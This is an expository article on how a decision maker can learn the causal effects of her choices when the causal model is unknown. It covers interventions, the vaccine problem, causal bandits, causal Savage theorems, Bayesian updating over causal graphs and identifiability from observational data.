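# Learning how decisions cause outcomes when the causal model is unknown

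## Options whose effects are not known

Decision theory, statistics and machine learning all study choice under an unknown causal mechanism. A decision maker has several options and does not know how each one causes its outcome, but she can learn about this from the results of her choices. *Playing against Nature* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) gives the example of a doctor whose patient may have a mutated form of a known disease. She can prescribe a pill or send the patient to surgery, and both carry risks. What happens to this patient helps her choose for the next one.

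The doctor can learn in two broad ways. In payoff learning, she estimates only how well each treatment works on average. In mechanism learning, she estimates how the treatments produce their results, or at least how probable each result is under each treatment. Averages are simpler to track, and they are often all she needs for a fixed set of treatments. They can be inadequate when a new treatment becomes available, or when the mechanism or her aims change.

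### Options, outcomes and utility

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues build the decision problem from a set of options, a set of outcomes, the uncertain events that link them, and the decision maker's preferences. A causal mechanism governs the uncertain events. If her preferences are consistent enough, a number u(c), the utility of outcome c, can stand in for them. An option a then has an expected payoff, which is the average utility of its outcomes:

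expected payoff of a = Σ P(c | do(a)) × u(c), summed over all outcomes c

The probabilities in this sum have to depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it.

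The dependence must also be causal. An option can be evidence that an outcome will occur without helping to cause it. Similarly, heads on a coin of unknown bias is evidence that the next toss will come up heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. The term do(a) in the formula distinguishes causing an outcome from being evidence for it.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no cycles. An arrow from X to Y means that a change in X may directly change Y, and X is then a parent of Y. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that an arrow assumes very little, because it only allows for a direct effect, and that the main assumptions are in the arrows left out. A causal model is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. Multiplying these probabilities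 gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables.

An intervention, do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and so deletes every arrow into X. The other variables respond to their parents as before. To get the new probabilities, one takes the product for the whole model and strikes out the factor for X:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = x)) = product of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) over every i except k

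This formula holds for states in which Xₖ has the value x, and all other states get probability zero. It is called the truncated factorisation formula. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) also lists the names g-formula, from James Robins's work in 1986, and manipulated density.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot feel it. The deficiency raises her probability of eating a banana from 10% to 90% and, separately, raises her probability of getting a migraine from 10% to 90%. Bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20.

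On days when Cheryl happens to eat a banana, she probably has the deficiency, and her chance of a migraine is about 65%. On days without a banana, it is about 12%. With these figures, eating the banana scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she ought to abstain. But if she sets the banana variable herself, the factor linking deficiency to banana drops out, and her chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether she eats the banana or not. Eating it then scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat it.

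Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own choice is an intervention in this sense. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with the idea and suggests that fixing them more or less leads back to older versions of causal decision theory. The dispute matters less when nothing influences both the choice and the outcome, because P(c | a) and P(c | do(a)) are then equal.

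The better of two treatments can look worse in a clinic's records. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. In one version of their example, treatment 0 cures the youngest 40% of patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 20%. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since only the oldest patients got it, while 25% of those on treatment 1 did. Assigning the treatments regardless of age would give recovery rates of 40% for treatment 0 and 20% for treatment 1.

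A reader could try to allow for age if the records included it, but they do not. The formula uses every variable in the full graph, including hidden ones, so an interventional probability cannot always be computed from the observed variables, as *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) notes. AI systems that learn from recorded data have the same problem. According to *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on such data learns what tends to follow when someone chose an action, but planning requires knowing what follows when the system itself takes it.

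### The vaccine problem

Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, devised a problem that shows the difference between knowing payoffs and knowing a mechanism. In the problem, bacteria produce a vaccine, and two genes, A and B, regulate production. Both genes are inactive until someone intervenes, and each active gene yields 100 units of payoff. The decision maker can apply substance L, apply substance W, or do nothing.

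W activates gene B with probability 0.75 and has no effect on gene A, so its average payoff is 75. The effect of L depends on which of two models is true. In the chain model, L activates A with probability 0.75, and an active A activates B with probability 0.75. L can affect B only through A. In the common-cause model, L activates each gene directly and independently with probability 0.65, and the genes do not affect each other.

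| Result of applying L | Payoff | Probability, chain | Probability, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both genes active | 200 | 0.5625 | 0.4225 |
| Only A active | 100 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| Only B active | 100 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1225 |
| Average payoff | | 131.25 | 130 |

Meder and Hagmayer chose the strengths 0.75 and 0.65 to make the averages almost equal. In either model, L yields much more vaccine than W, so a decision maker who wants the most vaccine should keep using L.

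Then a new substance becomes available that always activates gene A. In the formula, this option is do(A = active), which removes the factor for A and keeps the factor for B. In the chain model, B still depends on A, so it becomes active with probability 0.75, and the new option yields 100 + 75 = 175 on average. In the common-cause model, B depends on L, which nobody has applied, so B stays inactive and the new option yields 100. Most of the students Meder and Hagmayer tested chose correctly, switching to the new substance in the chain model and staying with L in the common-cause model.

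The difference between observing and intervening matters in this problem too. Under the common-cause model, a person who uses L repeatedly will find gene B active in 65% of the trials in which gene A is active, but activating A alone would have no effect on B.

### Bandit problems and regret

The bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a standard setting for learning payoffs. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs, picks one at each step and sees only what that machine pays. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials and Herbert Robbins's 1952 formulation. In Robbins's version, each option, or arm, has a fixed but unknown distribution of payoffs, and every choice produces an independent draw from it. The player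 has to balance choosing the arm that has done best so far against trying others that may turn out better.

The usual measure of success is regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. If μ* is the expected payoff of the best option and μᵢ that of option i, each choice of i loses μ* − μᵢ on average. Total regret is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the expected number of times the player picks that option. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret, since it compares the player with the option that is best on average, rather than the one that happened to give the highest payoff. In the chain model, before the new substance arrives, each use of W adds 56.25 to the regret, so twenty uses add 1,125.

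Simple regret is the expected gap in payoff between the best option and the one the learner recommends after a set number of experimental rounds. It ignores losses during those rounds. Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016), in *Causal Bandits*, prefer this measure for drug and policy testing, where a trial period ends in a lasting decision. They also define the causal bandit, a bandit problem in which the options are interventions on the variables of one causal graph and the learner sees the other variables after each choice. Any causal bandit becomes an ordinary bandit if the learner ignores everything it observes except the payoff.

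That is a poor trade-off in the vaccine problem. A payoff learner with long experience of L and W has accurate estimates of their payoffs, about 130 and 75, but neither helps her predict the payoff of the new substance. Her regret for choosing L was zero before the substance became available. Afterwards it is 43.75 per trial if the chain model is true, and still zero if the common-cause model is true.

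She could try it. One trial lowers her payoff by 30 on average in the common-cause model, and after repeated trials she could soon tell whether its average payoff is 175 or 100. So the case against payoff learning is strongest where trials are dangerous or slow, or where feedback has stopped, as it had in the experiment by the time the new substance appeared.

Better records help only up to a point. The spread of payoffs from L differs between the models (it pays nothing in 25% of trials under one and in about 12% under the other), so a learner considering both models could use the full list of past payoffs as evidence about which is correct. Meder and Hagmayer argue that even a learner who also tracked the genes and knew that each is worth 100 would fail if she had no record of how the genes affect each other.

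Even knowing exactly what follows L and W may not be enough to predict what the new substance will yield. Suppose that some unseen property of the cell makes both genes respond to L, so that L activates A in 75% of bacteria and, by a separate route, B in 75% of those. The results of L would match the chain column of the table exactly, but the new substance would yield 100, where the chain model predicts 175.

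### Two meanings of "reward function"

Writers on this subject use the term "reward function" for two things. One is the expected payoff of each option, such as 131 for L and 75 for W. The other is the utility of each outcome, such as 100 for an active gene. Bareinboim and colleagues use both senses in the same text. In an example about a shop's stock, the reward function gives the expected profit from each action at each stock level. In their general definition, it turns the results the agent cares about into a number, for instance by adding up the profits of successive days.

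The claim that someone "knows the reward function" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that she knows the expected payoff of every option, which leaves her nothing to learn for a single choice among them, or that she knows only the utility of every outcome, in which case she may have no idea which option to choose. In most of the tasks they study, Bareinboim and colleagues assume that the agent knows the utility of outcomes but lacks full knowledge of the environment.

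An expected payoff combines the mechanism with the utilities, and one generally cannot recover them from the total. Suppose gene A is now worth nothing and gene B is still worth 100. The expected payoff of L becomes 56.25 in the chain model and 65 in the common-cause model, so W, at 75, is now the better choice in both. A learner who knows the probability of each outcome under L and W can calculate this without further trials, but one who has stored only the old expected payoffs, 131 and 75, has to learn the new ones from scratch.

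### What a learner may lack

The learner may be missing the causal graph, the probabilities that go with it, the utilities, or more than one of these. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues begin with a decision maker who knows the whole causal model and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. If she knows only the graph, she can hold beliefs about each missing probability, act as though her current estimate were true, and revise it after each outcome. For a learner who does not know the graph either, they sketch an approach but leave how she should update her beliefs to future work.

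A correct causal graph gives little information about which option is best. In the clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues, flipping the sign of the treatment's effect, so that treatment 1 cures 60% of patients instead of 20%, changes the best treatment but leaves the graph the same. Utilities can also be unknown. A doctor may know exactly what a drug does and still be unsure how her patient weighs a longer life against the side effects.

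A decision maker who is unsure of the mechanism can still choose sensibly. In David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, she assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on what she does. She then uses those probabilities to calculate the average value of each option. In the vaccine problem, let p be her probability for the chain model, with the rest on the common-cause model. The new substance is worth 100 + 75p to her and L is worth 130 + 1.25p, so the new substance is better when p is above about 0.41. At even odds, the new substance is worth 137.50 and L about 130.60, so she should switch to the new substance even though she has never seen anyone use it.

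## Axioms for choice under an unknown mechanism, and a Bayesian way to learn it

The student who decided not to study treated passing and failing as facts that were already settled. A decision maker using Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice can avoid that mistake if the states of the world are detailed enough. In this theory, each act has a definite outcome in each state, and the decision maker does not know which state is actual. A state can therefore be read as a list of what every act would lead to. For the student there are four states: he would pass whatever he does, pass only if he studies, pass only if he does not, or fail whatever he does. Studying does not change which state is actual, but it is worth the effort if he thinks it likely enough that he would pass only if he studies.

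In Lewis's version of causal decision theory, hypotheses about what depends on the agent's choice take the place of Savage's states. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* calls them dependency hypotheses. Each combination of an act and a hypothesis has an outcome, just as each combination of an act and a state does in Savage's theory. The main difference is that Lewis requires the dependence to be causal, while Savage's theory leaves its nature open.

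Neither theory explains how experience with one option should affect beliefs about another. In the vaccine problem, applying a substance has four possible results, so three substances give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states, and Savage's axioms allow almost any probabilities over them. A trial of L shows what L did in one batch of bacteria. The decision maker's probabilities determine what, if anything, that result implies about the new substance, and a causal model is one way to relate the two substances.

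### The causal Savage theorem

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) puts causal models into Savage's framework, using a textbook version of his axioms. Roughly, the decision maker can compare any two simple gambles, her preferences are transitive, and if she prefers one outcome to another, she still does when she assumes that some possible event occurs. She can also match any other event to a reference event with a known probability, such as a spin of a fair wheel. Savage's theorem is that her preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are probabilities and utilities for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

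If she knows the causal model, she can use the formula for expected payoff from the previous section. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues credit this result to Judea Pearl and treat it as a causal version of an older theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, about gambles with known probabilities. Their own theorem is for a decision maker who does not know the model. Her preferences are rational in Savage's sense if and only if there are utilities u(c) and probabilities P(g) over a family of causal models such that she ranks options by

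value of a = Σ u(c) × [ Σ P_g(c | do(a)) × P(g) ]

The outer sum runs over outcomes c and the inner sum over models g. P_g(c | do(a)) is the probability of c under option a if model g is true. If the family consists of the chain and common-cause models, this calculation favours the new substance once her belief in the chain exceeds about 0.41.

The theorem needs one axiom that Savage did not have, which is that choosing an option amounts to intervening on a variable of the true causal model. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues say they add it to keep the proof simple. Unlike the other axioms, it is not a condition on preferences, and nobody could check it by watching what a person chooses. Schwarz's objections apply to it because it assumes that a choice is an intervention, which is disputed.

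The proof assumes much of what one might want it to establish. A "causal decision problem" is defined so that its uncertain events include the different ways the variables could be connected. Savage's theorem gives each of these a probability, as it would for any event, and with the added axiom the probability of an outcome can be written as P_g(c | do(a)). So the theorem describes how someone who already thinks in causal models should weigh them, but it does not show that a consistent decision maker has to think in them.

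Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues make three further assumptions about the mechanism, and these matter to different degrees.

They assume that no variable in the model has a cause outside it. The formula doesn't need this assumption if the decision maker includes models with hidden variables in her family, since P_g(c | do(a)) makes sense for those models too. The assumption matters mainly for learning, where it excludes the unseen cell property that would make L's results look exactly like those of the chain model.

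They also assume that the decision maker can intervene on only one variable, whose values are the options. L and W fit this easily, as two values of a variable "substance applied". The new substance does not fit if one describes it as setting gene A directly. One can make it a third value of the same variable, but then the model has to specify that it affects only gene A, and the decision maker might well be unsure of that.

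The last assumption is that the mechanism stays the same when someone intervenes. This seems reasonable for a single batch of bacteria, but it would be wrong for a drug that leads to resistance in the population it treats, unless the model includes resistance as a variable.

### What choices reveal about causal beliefs

For each option and outcome, the inner sum in the theorem is the probability of the outcome averaged over models. A single choice depends on beliefs about the mechanism only through these averages, so people with quite different beliefs can make the same choice.

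Suppose Ana gives the chain and common-cause models a probability of one half each. For her, L activates both genes with probability 0.4925, only A with 0.2075, only B with about 0.114 and neither with about 0.186. The new substance activates B with probability 0.375. Ben is certain of a mechanism that has exactly these probabilities. They therefore agree on the value of each option, and both choose the new substance. Then they see a trial of L in which only gene B becomes active. This is impossible in the chain model, so Ana now values the new substance at 100 and goes back to L. Ben has learned nothing and stays with the new substance.

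We can represent any decision maker who meets the theorem's conditions in the same way, as certain of a model with a single arrow from option to outcome, using her averaged probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees that some beliefs about mechanisms fit her choices, but it does not identify which beliefs she has.

A richer set of choices can reveal more about a decision maker's causal beliefs. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider preferences over interventions on any set of variables in the model, including conditional interventions of the form "if X, then do this, otherwise do that". They infer causal beliefs mainly from indifference. Suppose a decision maker wants gene B to be active. If, for a cell in a given condition, she is indifferent between activating only gene A and activating both A and B, she must think that activating A would also activate B.

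They state five axioms about such preferences. One is a consistency condition that yields probabilities and utilities, and three ensure that the answers to the indifference tests behave like a causal model. For instance, setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and effects must not form a cycle. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some causal model, with probabilities for the background conditions and utilities for the outcomes, represents them. The model is unique exactly when each indifference test identifies a single value. If the decision maker did not care about gene B, she would be indifferent whatever she believed about it, and we could not infer from her choices what she thinks activates it.

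The remaining axiom, Model Uniqueness, restricts the theorem severely. It requires the decision maker to be certain of the model's equations and uncertain only about background conditions, which excludes Ana. Adding a background variable whose value is "chain" or "common cause" could make the theorem apply to her, but an observer would then need to know her preferences over plans like "if the chain model is true, use the new substance". Such plans make sense as hypothetical bets, but she could not carry them out without already knowing which model is true.

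Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, use another kind of evidence. Their decision maker reads a dataset, interprets it with her own causal graph and chooses the option that seems best. An analyst watches how her choices change as the data change. In their example, a doctor treats Alzheimer's disease and has simulated records on two features of the brain, plaques and tangles:

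| | No tangles | Tangles |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy among patients without plaque | 60% | 20% |
| Healthy among patients with plaque | 70% | 30% |

Nearly all patients on treatment *a* have no plaque, and a quarter of them have tangles. Nearly all patients on treatment *b* have plaque, and three quarters of them have tangles. A doctor who thinks the treatment influences tangles predicts that 50% of patients will be healthy on *a* (¾ × 60% + ¼ × 20%) and 40% on *b*. Another doctor thinks the tangles were there first and influenced who got which treatment, so she uses the overall rate of tangles, one half, for both treatments and predicts 40% for *a* and 50% for *b*. The two doctors' causal graphs fit any dataset equally well, but the first doctor chooses *a* and the second chooses *b*.

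For a broad class of graphs, Ellis and Thysen prove that such choices reveal which outcome the decision maker cares about, which variables she regards as common causes of her action and something else, and the shortest causal chains from the action or those variables to the outcome. Longer chains that a shorter one already covers do not affect her choices. If a doctor thinks treatment affects health only through plaque, her choices are the same whether or not she also thinks some of plaque's effect runs through tangles.

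Ellis and Thysen call their decision maker "dogmatic" about her graph because she never revises it in response to data. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, likewise gives Savage-style axioms that hold exactly when a single causal graph represents the decision maker's preferences. Philosophers had earlier sought a similar foundation for causal decision theory itself, and Brad Armendt offers one to put the theory on an equal footing with its rivals. Of the theorems about causal graphs discussed here, only the one by Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues allows for doubt about the graph, and it also reveals the least about what the decision maker believes.

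### Updating beliefs about the model

The causal Savage theorem concerns a single choice. For a series of choices, the decision maker also needs a rule for updating P(g). *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses Bayes' theorem for this. After an intervention, the decision maker multiplies her probability for each model by the probability that the model would have produced what she observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

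With only two models it is easier to follow the odds. Each result of L multiplies the odds in favour of the chain by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

| Result of applying L | Odds for the chain multiplied by | How often, if the chain is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both genes active | 1.33 | 56.25% |
| Only A active | 0.82 | 18.75% |
| Only B active | 0 | never |
| Neither active | 2.04 | 25% |

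To see how fast she learns, one takes the natural logarithm of each multiplier and averages, using the frequencies in the last column. If the chain is true, the average is

0.5625 × 0.286 − 0.1875 × 0.193 + 0.25 × 0.713 ≈ 0.30

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so a learner who starts at even odds needs about ten trials to reach them. The number of trials needed varies by chance. If the possible results, in the table's order, occur six, two and two times in ten trials, the odds are about 16 to 1, while counts of five, two and three give about 24 to 1.

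If the common-cause model is true, she will probably find out sooner. In that model, B alone becomes active in 22.75% of trials, and a single such result rules out the chain. She has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one within ten trials.

She loses nothing by running these trials, because L is the better of the two original substances under both models. She would learn nothing about which model is true from trials of W, because its results have the same probabilities under both. She can act on what she learns well before the odds reach 20 to 1. If she began with a probability of 0.2 for the chain and the chain is true, three or four trials of L would on average take her past the threshold of 0.41.

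A forward-looking decision maker also values what she can learn from an option. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, the value of an option is its expected utility now plus the discounted value of choosing again tomorrow with updated beliefs. Suppose the new substance has arrived, her probability for the chain is 0.35, and two trials remain. For a single trial, L is better, at 130.4 against about 126.3. But one trial of the new substance may show that the chain is true, because gene B can become active only if it is. Without discounting, the best plan that starts with the new substance yields about 268.2 over the two trials, compared with about 262.7 for the best plan that starts with L. So she should try the new substance first, even though she thinks it is probably worse.

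All of this assumes that the true model is among those she considers. A model that starts with zero probability stays at zero however often she updates. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story from colonial India, in which a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras and the locals start to breed them. In their formal version, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5. No model he believed possible could have produced this result, so he can't use Bayes' theorem to update his beliefs.

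They solve this by giving each decision maker a fallback belief for every such surprise, with consistency conditions that link these beliefs. The governor's fallback belief includes the breeding, and he withdraws the bounty. This describes what happens after a surprise, but not how to arrive at good fallback beliefs. Halpern and colleagues interpret them as an analyst's description of how the decision maker will react, which the decision maker need not be able to foresee. In an extension, the decision maker knows she may be missing something. She gives each option a probability of producing a surprise and puts a value on being surprised, without being able to say what the surprise would be. Even then, if her preferred option never surprises her, she may never discover she was wrong.

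### Learning with a known graph

A learner who knows the graph but not its probabilities can keep simple counts. The 2018 method of Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues goes as follows:

1. For each variable, and for each combination of values of its parents, she keeps one count for every value the variable can take. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities.
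2. From her current beliefs she forms a complete causal model.
3. She treats that model as true, computes P(c | do(a)) for each option and picks the option with the highest expected payoff.
4. She observes the values of all the variables.
5. For each variable, she adds one to the count for the value that occurred, in the row that matches its parents' values. Then she returns to step 2.

In the chain model, gene B has a row for the case where gene A is active. If she starts that row with a count of 1 for "active" and 1 for "inactive", she estimates a probability of one half that B is active when A is. If A then becomes active in eight trials and B follows in six of them, the counts become 7 and 3 and her estimate rises to 0.7. Trials in which A stays inactive don't change this row. She can use the same row when she later considers the new substance, which sets A directly, so her experience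 with L carries over to an option she has never tried.

For a single choice, a decision maker who is unsure of the causal model loses nothing by treating an estimate of it as true, provided she uses the average of each Dirichlet distribution and her beliefs about the different rows are independent. The probability of an outcome is a sum of products of entries from separate rows, and independence makes the average of each product equal to the product of the averages. The result is therefore the same as in the causal Savage theorem. However, she loses the value of information, because she never picks an option in order to learn from it. If she instead draws the model at random from her beliefs, she experiments to some extent, and the researchers' later account describes the method this way.

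They tested the method by simulating the example of the doctor with two treatments. The simulation has four binary variables: the disease, the treatment, whether the patient survives a reaction to the treatment, and whether the patient lives. Each treatment works against only one of the diseases, and the more effective treatment is also riskier. The doctor knows the graph and can set only the treatment. After each patient, she observes the values of all four variables, including which disease the patient had.

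The baselines were random choice and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and has no causal model.

| Length of run | Average reward of the causal learner |
|---|---|
| 20 rounds | Below Q-learning; similar to random choice until round 11 |
| 50 rounds | Close to Q-learning; above random choice |
| 100 rounds | Slightly above Q-learning |
| 200 rounds | Very similar to Q-learning |

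The slow start is unsurprising because the causal learner has to estimate eleven numbers: one for how common the diseases are, two for the reaction and eight for survival given disease, treatment and reaction. A payoff learner needs only two here, one per treatment. The test also gave her no chance to benefit from the extra knowledge, because no new treatment appeared and the mechanism and the goal stayed the same. And the simulation returned the most likely outcome of each treatment, whereas outcomes in a real clinic would vary by chance. The test shows little more than that a causal learner can keep up with a payoff learner on the payoff learner's own task.

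Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) repeat these results in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*. They also conjecture that if another method is known to converge to the best achievable reward, the causal learner's rewards will eventually stay arbitrarily close to that method's. They leave the proof to future work.

### Learning with an unknown graph

In principle, the same method works when the graph is unknown too. The learner gives each possible graph a probability and keeps a separate set of counts for each. After each new result, it multiplies each graph's probability by the probability of that result under that graph. But the number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281.

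In 2020 Gonzalez-Soto, Feliciano-Avelino, Sucar and Escalante proposed a way to handle this case, which the 2018 method left open, in *Causal Structure Learning* (not the 2017 work of the same name). Their learner holds a separate probability for each possible arrow, starting at one half. In each round she draws a graph by including each arrow with its current probability, then takes an action and observes all the variables. She updates her belief in each arrow in proportion to the probability of the observation under that graph. This is a shortcut, since an exact calculation would compare all the graphs that contain the arrow with all those that do not. An expert also provides a partial order of the variables, which rules out some arrows from the start.

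The researchers ran the hospital example ten times for 50 rounds with each of three ways of choosing treatments. One chose at random throughout, and the other two began at random and moved towards the treatment that looked best, one at a steady pace and the other quickly. Random choice was best for finding the true graph. Moving quickly earned the highest reward, about the same as Q-learning on the same schedule, but the learner ended up with a less accurate view of the mechanism. Her belief that the reaction affects survival stayed much lower than under the other two policies, and her belief that the disease affects survival seemed to move in the wrong direction.

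In a second test, the learner had to learn only the graph. She flipped switches at random to find out which switches controlled which lights. There were five, seven or nine lights, which gave 30, 56 or 90 possible arrows, counting those from an extra action of doing nothing. After 50 rounds her beliefs were close to the true wiring in every case. The hardest cases were those in which several switches controlled the same light, probably because it was unclear which switch was responsible. The task had no noise, and the learner knew in advance that switches affect lights and not the reverse.

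Meder, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Observing and intervening*, compared a Bayesian learner, which infers both the graph and its probabilities, with a simple rule that distinguishes causes from effects but ignores the rest of the structure. In their computer simulations, the simple rule performed very well by comparison. Together with the hospital results, this suggests that a learner often doesn't need a full posterior over graphs to choose well among familiar options.

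### Several players and one mechanism

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues extend their 2019 theorem to games in which several players face the same unknown mechanism. Each player i has her own utilities and her own beliefs P_i(g) about which causal model is true, possibly after a private signal. When she picks option aᵢ and the others pick a₋ᵢ, her expected payoff is

Σ uᵢ(c) × [ Σ P_g(c | do(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) × P_i(g) ]

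A combination of options is a causal Nash equilibrium if no player expects to gain by changing only her own option. The players do not have to agree about the mechanism.

Suppose two laboratories choose between L and the new substance, and supplies are so short that each gets only half the payoff if both choose the same one. The first laboratory's probability for the chain is 0.6, so it values the new substance at 145 and L at 130.75. The second's probability is 0.2, so it values the new substance at 115 and L at 130.25. It is an equilibrium for each laboratory to use the substance it thinks better, but also for each to use the one it thinks worse, because a laboratory that switched alone would get only half the payoff of the better one.

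Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues take their guarantee that an equilibrium exists from standard game theory. The guarantee requires, among other things, that each player's set of options be convex, meaning that any mixture of two options is also an option. A short list of treatments or substances does not meet this condition unless players can choose among them at random. The definition also covers only a single round and has no rule for how players should revise their beliefs about the mechanism after seeing the results of one another's choices.

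## Proofs of what observation and experiment can identify

Under Bayes' theorem, data change the odds between two causal models only if the models give those data different probabilities. If the models give the same probabilities to everything the learner could observe, no amount of data will change the odds. A quantity such as P(c | do(a)) is identifiable from a given kind of data if every model that meets the stated assumptions and fits unlimited data of that kind gives it the same value. Economists use the word similarly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent ones. Identification is difficult with records of people's choices because those choices often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcomes.

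### Graphs that observation cannot separate

Suppose a biologist observes untreated bacteria, half of which contain substance L. Gene A is active in 75% of the bacteria with L and in none of the others. Gene B is active in 75% of the bacteria in which A is active and in none of the others. L and B are correlated overall, but not among the bacteria in which A is active, nor among those in which A is inactive.

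Three graphs fit these figures exactly. In the first, L activates A, which activates B. In the second, A activates B and also makes the cell produce L. In the third, B activates A, which makes the cell produce L. Graphs that fit exactly the same observational distributions are called Markov equivalent.

The biologist wants gene B active, which is worth 100 units per cell. Adding L costs 5 units and activating A costs 30. Her average net payoff depends on which graph is true:

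| True graph | Do nothing | Add L | Activate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| L → A → B | 28.1 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| L ← A → B | 28.1 | 23.1 | 45.0 |
| L ← A ← B | 28.1 | 23.1 | −1.9 |

She should add L if the first graph is true, activate A if the second is, and leave the bacteria alone if the third is. Observing more untreated bacteria won't help her choose.

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl found a simple test for equivalence in 1990, which *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) restates. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third and no arrow joins the first two. In the v-structure L → A ← B, for example, L and B are independent overall but generally correlated among bacteria with A in the same state.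 No other graph on these three variables has that pattern, so observation alone can identify this graph.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, sort all 25 graphs on three variables into 11 equivalence classes:

| Pattern of arrows | Number of classes | Graphs in each |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 1 |
| One arrow | 3 | 2 |
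| Two arrows, no v-structure | 3 | 3 |
| Two arrows forming a v-structure | 3 | 1 |
| All three pairs joined | 1 | 6 |

When all three pairs are joined, observation cannot identify the direction of any arrow. Gillispie (2013) counted classes for up to ten variables in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* and found that the ratio of classes to graphs seems to level off at about 0.267. That is fewer than four graphs per class on average, and classes with a single graph are the most common. But classes can be much larger in densely connected systems. If every pair among ten variables is joined, the class has 10!, or about 3.6 million, graphs.

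These results assume no hidden common causes and no feedback. They also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. More can be identified under stronger assumptions. Xu and Zhang (2026) note in *FOCUS* that a linear model becomes identifiable from observation alone if its noise is non-Gaussian or if all its noise terms have the same variance.

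### What do-calculus recovers from a known graph

Someone who knows the graph and observes all its variables can calculate the effect of any intervention from observational data. If some variables are hidden, she may still be able to. Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, is a method for finding out. It has three rules for rewriting probabilities, which Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) set out in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*. Each has a condition that one checks on the graph. Roughly:

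1. Drop an observation if it carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace do(z) with the observation z if z and the outcome are associated only through the effects of z.
3. Drop do(z) if the intervention cannot affect the outcome.

Take Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines, and suppose a daily blood test records the deficiency, d. Ordinary probability gives

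P(migraine | do(banana)) = Σ P(migraine | do(banana), d) × P(d | do(banana)), summed over both values of d

Bananas don't affect the deficiency in this example, so rule 3 turns the last factor into P(d). Once d is fixed, nothing else links eating a banana to migraines, so rule 2 replaces do(banana) with banana in the first factor. Cheryl can now calculate every term from her records, and the sum is again 0.26.

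The calculation also requires positivity, which means that every combination of observed values has a nonzero probability. The clinic that gave treatment 0 only to its oldest patients fails this condition. Even if its records included age, they would contain no younger patients on treatment 0, so nobody could use them to estimate how well it works for younger patients.

Without the blood test, the deficiency is a hidden common cause, and the effect of bananas is no longer identifiable. Her migraine rates, 65% on banana days and 12% on other days, fit a model in which the deficiency produces the difference as well as they fit one in which bananas cause the extra migraines. She should eat the banana if the first model is true and avoid it if the second is.

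Her records still limit the possibilities a little. She eats a banana on 26% of days, and on 17% of all days she has both a banana and a migraine. If she ate a banana every day, she would get a migraine on at least 17% of days and at most 91%, since nobody knows whether she would have had one on the other 74% if she had eaten a banana. By the same reasoning, if she never ate bananas, she would get migraines on between 9% and 35% of days. In her utilities, eating is worth between −17.2 and −2.4 and abstaining between −7 and −1.8. These ranges overlap, so she can't tell from the records alone which choice is better.

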